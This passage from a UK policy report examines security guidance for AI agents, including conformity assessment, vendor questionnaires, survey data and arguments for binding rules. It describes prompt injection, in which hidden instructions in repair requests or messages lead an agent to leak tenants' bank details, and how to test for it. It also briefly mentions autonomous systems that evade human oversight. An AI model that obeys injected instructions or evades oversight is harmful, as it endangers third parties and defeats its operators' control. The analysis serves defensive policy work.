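Professional and trade bodies can reach the people who do the work. techUK has offered to help DSIT increase adoption, and DSIT supports the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the profession. Security staff whose training covers the Code may apply its principles even in companies whose directors don't know about it.

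The NCSC's advice may matter most for agents, because organisations often read it when they are planning a system or dealing with an incident. Its May 2026 summary referred those readers to EN 304 223. A company that only wanted to know whether to give an agent access to its mailbox could therefore come across the standard.

### The missing certificate

Buyers who ask for evidence of compliance need to know what counts as evidence. Sotiropoulos deliberately left this out of the Implementation Guide because standards bodies have their own process for writing conformity assessments and the certification sector has a key role.

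ETSI intends to fill the gap with TS 104 216, its companion specification on conformity. techUK reported in January 2026 that the specification was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it by early December. ETSI previously produced an assessment method for its standard on internet-connected consumer devices (Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*).

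An assessment method has to turn each provision into a check that two assessors would carry out in the same way. This is easy for some provisions, such as 6.4, which requires Developers and System Operators to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. An assessor can look for the policy on the website. Provision 2.2, which requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, is much harder to check because somebody has to decide which attacks to try, how many times, and what success rate is acceptable. If, as David C argues, nobody can rule out prompt injection, a pass mark of zero successful attacks would be misleading, because an agent that passed would only have resisted the attacks in the test.

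Agents also change after they are tested. A certificate issued in March may not apply in June if the vendor has moved to a new model or rewritten a tool description. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) offers a way to address this problem. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped to write the specification. The institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* explains that the method translates legal and technical requirements into measurable criteria and then monitors them continuously. This suits an agent better than an annual inspection, but the method is general, and someone would still have to write the criteria for permissions and prompt injection.

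Commercial AI assurance schemes are appearing, but not for security testing. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, LLM performance, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A model can perform well and still follow a stranger's instruction, so a performance certificate would be a poor substitute for a security test.

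The government is trying to develop the market for AI assurance. It published DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) in September 2025, and in June 2026 it set up a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026)). DSIT had already found that a significant number of UK firms offer security services that map to the Code. A vendor can therefore pay a specialist to attack its agent, but two specialists may run different tests. There appears to be no certificate showing that an agent meets the Code or EN 304 223.

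The Code requires testing but only recommends independent testers (9.2.1), so a vendor whose own developers test the agent can meet every requirement. DSIT's draft had more detailed requirements for red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. DSIT cut these back after some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

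A certificate would bring its own problems. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* warns that organisations have complied fully with standards and still had poor security. It also warns that a dogmatic focus on compliance can make security worse, especially when the same budget funds both. For instance, a vendor might spend its money on documents for an assessor instead of a proxy that keeps credentials away from the model.

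### A questionnaire for the repairs agent

Suppose the housing association decides to buy its repairs agent from a software vendor that built it on another company's model and runs it on its own servers. The association sends the vendor a questionnaire based on the Code and receives confident answers.

| Question | Vendor's answer | What the association can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
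| Do you meet EN 304 223? | "Yes, fully" | Whether the vendor will put this in the contract | Whether it is true |
| How can people report vulnerabilities? (6.4) | A link to a policy | The policy, and whether the contact address works | How quickly the vendor fixes problems |
| What can the agent do in our systems? (2.6) | A list of permissions | The whole list, because the association creates the accounts | How the vendor protects the credentials |
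| Who tested it for prompt injection? (9.1, 9.2.1) | A summary of a specialist's report | The tester, date, methods and model version | Resistance to attacks that nobody tried |
| What do you log? (12.1) | "Every tool call" | Logs from a trial, compared with its own records | Calls that never reach its systems |
| Will you warn us before you update the model? (7.4) | "30 days' notice" | Nothing, until the first update | Whether the vendor always knows about changes to the model |

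The most reliable answers are about the association's own systems, because it can test limits there itself, such as the £500 approval threshold, regardless of what the vendor wrote on the form.

Testing for prompt injection gives a less certain result. The association could submit 100 invented repair requests containing hidden instructions and check whether the agent obeys any. If it obeys none, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate all 100 attacks would fail roughly one time in 20. An attacker who adapts to the agent's responses might succeed much more often.

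The specialist's report would help here, but the vendor may refuse to release it in full. Refusing would not necessarily depart from the Code, because even if the association counts as a System Operator, the Code only recommends that Developers share their test findings (9.3) and design documentation (8.1) with it.

Questions about the model are even harder to answer, because the vendor does not control it. The vendor has its own duty of due diligence under 2.7, but it may only have read the model company's public documentation, in which case the association would receive the vendor's summary of what the model company says about itself.

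The vendor may also send an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages information security. The certificate is useful evidence that the vendor has working security processes, but it does not show how this particular agent behaves when it reads a hostile message.

The association will learn more by asking vendors for evidence than by asking for assurances. Almost any vendor will say yes to "Do you apply least privilege?", but one that hasn't reviewed its agent's access will find it harder to respond well to "Send us the list of tools that the agent can call, and the reason for each."

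The housing association can then attach the vendor's answers to the contract. The terms could require notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, and allow the association to repeat its trial afterwards. They could also give it access to the logs and set a deadline for reporting incidents. These terms do not make the agent safer by themselves, but they give the vendor a reason to check its answers before signing. A vendor that accepts them from an association with 20,000 homes may refuse them to a lettings agency with six staff. The agency would then have to rely on the standard contract and the limits it can set in its own accounts.

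## Whether organisations follow the guidance, and the case for binding rules

The housing association's questionnaire puts real pressure on a vendor only if many other customers ask similar questions. Nobody appears to have measured how many do, how many UK organisations have adopted the Code, or how many have heard of it. The available figures cover related subjects, such as AI security in general and other government codes.

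### What the surveys measure

The most useful figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of UK businesses and charities. The fieldwork ran from August to December 2025, before any of the agent-specific guidance came out, so the results can't show whether that guidance has changed anything.

Among businesses, 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had cyber security practices to manage its risks. The share among businesses already using AI is probably higher than 24%, since those only considering it have little reason to have such practices yet. But a "practice" might be no more than a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, and the headline figures do not separate chatbots from agents.

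When interviewers also asked about two of the Code's sister codes by name, 22% of businesses recognised the Software Security Code of Practice and 16% the Cyber Governance Code. Some respondents may have said yes to a title that merely sounded familiar, which would make these figures too high. The software code had been out only since May 2025, yet more businesses recognised it than recognised Cyber Essentials (17%), which the government launched in 2014. When businesses had to name their own sources of advice, only 1% mentioned the NCSC. A further 27% mentioned outside consultants, who may pass on NCSC advice without saying where it came from.

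Some of the Code's requirements resemble ordinary security measures that the survey does cover.

| Subject in the Code | Nearest survey question | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on suppliers (2.7) | Reviews the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| Incident plans (6.5) | Has a formal incident response plan | 25% | 76% |
| Staff awareness (principle 1) | Ran training or awareness activities | 19% | 84% |

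The figure on suppliers matters most, because the government's plan depends on customers asking their suppliers questions. Only 6% of businesses look beyond their immediate suppliers, and the company that makes a vendor's AI model is usually further up the supply chain. The plan therefore has a fair chance of working for products that large companies buy, but very little chance for an email assistant sold to lettings agencies.

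Cyber Essentials shows how far a voluntary scheme can spread with much more support than the Code has. It offers a certificate, which the government requires for some public contracts. After 11 years, 5% of businesses held the certificate, although 24% reported having all five of the scheme's controls. Organisations can evidently follow good practice without signing up to a scheme, and the same may be true of the Code. Cyber Essentials is also growing. The share of large businesses with a certificate rose from 21% to 35% in one year, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to 30 June 2026.

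There is even less independent evidence on agents. There appears to be no representative survey of how many UK organisations run them, or how many of those organisations restrict what their agents can reach. In a global survey by the World Economic Forum, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but that figure measures concern, and organisations that are concerned may still give agents broad access.

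### How a voluntary code for connected devices became law

The UK has tried voluntary guidance before, in October 2018, when the government published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras, speakers and toys. Many of these devices shipped with the same password, so an attacker who knew it could take over thousands at once. In 2016 criminals did this to cameras and routers with a program called Mirai, then used the devices to knock several major websites offline.

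The device code had 13 guidelines. The first three were for manufacturers to avoid default passwords, give the public a way to report vulnerabilities, and keep software updated. HP and Centrica Hive were the first companies to commit to the code. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. ETSI later took the same two steps with the AI Code.

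Companies were slow to follow the device code. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked each year whether about 330 device companies had a public way to report vulnerabilities, which costs little more than a web page and someone to read the messages. It found one at 9.7% of them in 2018, 13.3% in 2019 and 18.9% in 2020. At that pace, half would have had one by about 2027. The check covered only one guideline, the one companies had the least excuse to ignore, and it can't show how much of the rise was due to the code.

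The government consulted in 2019 on making the first three guidelines compulsory and announced in January 2020 that it would legislate. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code was published.

The law is much narrower than the code. A manufacturer must give each device a unique password or let the user set one. It must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people can expect a response. It must also state how long it will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Manufacturers can comply by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The code's other ten guidelines are still voluntary. Importers and retailers have legal duties too, and the regulator can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide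 revenue, whichever is higher.

The voluntary years gave Parliament tested wording and an international standard to refer to, but they also left buyers with insecure devices for a long time. If the AI Code took as long to become law, its first binding rules would arrive in the summer of 2030.

### How far agents resemble these devices

The lettings agency can't see its assistant's sandbox, just as the owner of a cheap camera could not see its software. In both cases one supplier makes much the same product for many customers, so a single flaw affects all of them. It also harms people who never bought the product, such as those who could not reach websites in 2016 because of the cameras.

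No test for prompt injection is as conclusive as checking a camera for a default password, which takes an inspector a few minutes and gives the same result every time. The manufacturer also determines most of a camera's security before selling it, whereas an agent's danger depends heavily on the permissions its customer grants. And many organisations build their own agents on a rented model, so no retailer or importer handles a finished product that a regulator could withdraw from sale.

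A law modelled on the device rules would therefore have to focus on features that a supplier controls and an inspector can check. Rules like these would fit, but they are illustrations, not government proposals.

| Rule for devices | Possible rule for agents | Nearest provision in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| No shared default password | Customers can give the agent its own account and withdraw its access at any time | 2.6, which limits permissions but does not require a separate account |
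| A public contact for reporting vulnerabilities | The same | 6.4 |
| A stated period for security updates | Notice before the supplier changes the model or adds a tool | 7.4, which covers models but not tools |

None of these rules would prevent prompt injection. They would help careful customers limit the damage, but careless ones could still connect the agent to everything.

### Binding rules that already reach some agents

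The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover essential services such as energy, transport, health and water, along with larger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. These organisations must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. The regulations do not mention agents, but they apply to the systems that a service depends on, so a hospital trust that uses an agent to order medicines has to secure it like any other such system.

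The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these regulations. According to the Lords debate of July 2026 published by Westminster Brief, it would add data centres above a certain size, companies managing large electricity flows to smart appliances, and large and medium managed service providers, which run IT services for other organisations. Regulators could also designate individual companies as critical suppliers. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May confirmed the Bill would carry over into the next session. The Bill had completed its Lords committee stage by mid-September, but does not appear to have become law by early December.

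The Bill has no separate category for AI suppliers, so whether it covers one depends on what the company does. A medium-sized vendor whose agent installs patches on customers' servers would probably count as a managed service provider, because it manages their IT through access to their systems. A vendor whose agent answers enquiries about flats probably would not. A model company might be designated as a critical supplier if its failure could seriously disrupt a hospital or a power company. A list of House of Lords amendments published by UK Parliament in August includes one meant to find out whether the digital services in scope include large language models and chatbots.

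The Bill would not cover the housing association or the lettings agency. Data protection law applies to them, but its security duty covers only personal data, so it gives no protection when an AI agent empties a bank account.

The EU has gone further. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so the article would cover the CV scorer in David C's example, but generally not an assistant that answers enquiries about flats. The classification depends on a system's purpose, so an agent's freedom to act does not by itself make it high-risk. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to as late as December 2027 for uses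 such as recruitment.

### Weak incentives and harm to other people

Supporters of a mandate claim that most firms will not secure their agents properly unless the law makes them. The breaches survey offers some support, since the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000. DSIT's argument that an attack costs more than good security is plausible for a hospital, but a small firm judging by its own experience would conclude that security is hardly worth paying for. The NCSC says in *Cyber chief*, a news release about attacks on critical infrastructure, that "tech on the cheap" has left UK organisations exposed to attackers who use AI to find old weaknesses.

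Opponents can use the same figures to argue that, if most breaches cost nothing, a rule for every business would mostly prevent trivial losses at considerable expense. But the survey records businesses' own estimates of what a breach cost them, and DSIT acknowledges that it does not capture rare, very expensive incidents well. It also leaves out costs that fall on others. If the lettings agency's assistant sends tenants' bank details to a thief, the tenants could lose their savings, but the survey would count only the agency's own losses, which may be an afternoon's work and some goodwill.

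Harm to third parties is the best reason for a mandate. The tenants did not choose the assistant, can't inspect it and have no contract with its supplier. Advice to buyers does little for people like them, or for the volunteer who had to fend off AISI's test agent.

Ministers reply that the law should concentrate on services people can't do without. In the Commons committee debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*, the minister said the Bill was aimed at unacceptable risks to daily life where there are few or no alternatives, and warned against "unnecessary burdens where other measures are available". Customers can shop elsewhere if a supermarket's systems fail, but patients can't easily find another hospital.

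This argument is convincing for services that stop working, but less so for agents, because agents can harm people through their actions. Being able to use another lettings agency does not help a tenant whose passport has already leaked. The argument also depends on "other measures" working, and the figures for supplier checks and Cyber Essentials suggest that these measures work slowly.

### Speed, cost and international alignment

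One objection to binding rules is that they would be out of date before they took effect. If Parliament had made the Code binding in early 2025, firms would now be working to a text whose provisions do not mention indirect prompt injection. The NCSC calls its August advice interim. Existing cyber law has also been slow to change. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that reviews in 2020 and 2022 found the NIS Regulations unfit for purpose, and the Bill meant to fix them was still in Parliament in autumn 2026.

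One way round this is to put broad duties in an Act and the details in regulations that ministers can change more quickly. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the Bill does this by letting the government amend its scope and security requirements through secondary legislation. That flexibility reduces parliamentary scrutiny. The Lords committee that examines such powers objected to one of them, and an amendment in another UK Parliament list would have removed that power. Some requirements also stay useful for a long time, such as a public contact for reporting vulnerabilities, which was a good idea in 2018 and will still be one for whatever replaces today's agents.

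Cost is a stronger objection to making the whole Code binding. The survey's figures imply that about 440,000 UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025. Applying the Code's 49 "shall" provisions to all of them would require a café with a booking assistant to carry out threat modelling. Regulators could inspect only a tiny fraction of these businesses, and Pinsent Masons reports that MPs already doubted whether regulators had the capacity and expertise to enforce the Bill. Without enforcement, the burden would fall mostly on businesses that complied voluntarily.

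The device law avoided most of this by regulating manufacturers and sellers, so camera owners have no paperwork. A mandate for agents could likewise apply to the companies that sell them. Small vendors would still have costs, but exempting them would leave a gap, because a start-up with six employees can sell an agent to a hospital. A short list of cheap requirements would be fairer to small vendors than a long list with an exemption. Vendors would pass some of the cost on to customers, but it costs far less for a vendor to write one tool list for a thousand customers than for each customer to work it out.

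International alignment was one of the government's main reasons for not legislating in 2025. A British rule that differed from other countries' rules might lead companies to delay products in the UK, and it would add to an already heavy compliance burden. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs dealing with overlapping UK and EU regimes. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

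Yet the EU's rules also weaken this objection, because many larger vendors will have to meet binding security requirements there anyway, and a similar British rule would cost them little. The UK also legislated on devices before the EU's Act was in force, and limited the friction by relying on an ETSI standard. Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that included a "presumption of conformity with recognised standards". If a law on agents contained such a presumption, a vendor that met EN 304 223 could generally assume that it complied. However, nobody can yet certify an agent against EN 304 223, and the EU may recognise a different standard.

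These arguments are strong against making the whole Code compulsory, but much weaker against a few checkable duties for companies that sell agents, where the harm to outsiders is real and the cost is modest. The main remaining doubt is how much such duties would help while customers still choose the agents' permissions.

### The government's position in late 2026

In February 2026 an MP proposed amendments on AI and incident reporting to the Bill. The minister opposed them, saying that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority. The government preferred to deal with AI risks mainly at the point of use. The MP withdrew the amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

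Ministers have changed their minds on part of this since the summer's incidents. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (MLex, 2026) describes a much stricter proposal in an amendment list published in late August, which would require regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. It is hard to see how a company could prove this about a general-purpose model, for much the same reason that nobody can prove an agent immune to prompt injection.

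On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not look to law alone. The Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill to protect essential services from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The headline of Collins (2026), *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, was blunter than the policy. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, so organisations will not know the detail for some time.

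Near misses may prove the most contested part. The government wants to learn from incidents that almost caused harm, but Baroness Neville-Jones proposed that the Bill's definition of a data centre incident should no longer include events that "could have had" a significant impact. Companies have an understandable interest in a narrow definition, since an agent may try and fail to reach a forbidden address many times a day. But excluding every failed attempt would mean losing the best early warnings.

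For ordinary businesses the government still relies on persuasion. Its Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in July, commits companies to make cyber security a board responsibility, join an NCSC warning service and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. It does not commit them to follow the AI Code. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) reported that the pledge had 60 signatories and no enforcement mechanism. By mid-September it had more than 140 signatories.

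Responsibility for the Code has probably moved as well. In July DSIT's cyber security team joined the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose predecessor of almost the same name published the device code in 2018. In January 2025 DSIT also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no such bill appears to have reached Parliament. Such a bill would apply to those developers, not to the many firms that build agents on their models. The October measures concern serious incidents and essential services, so they would probably not cover a company selling an email assistant to lettings agencies either.
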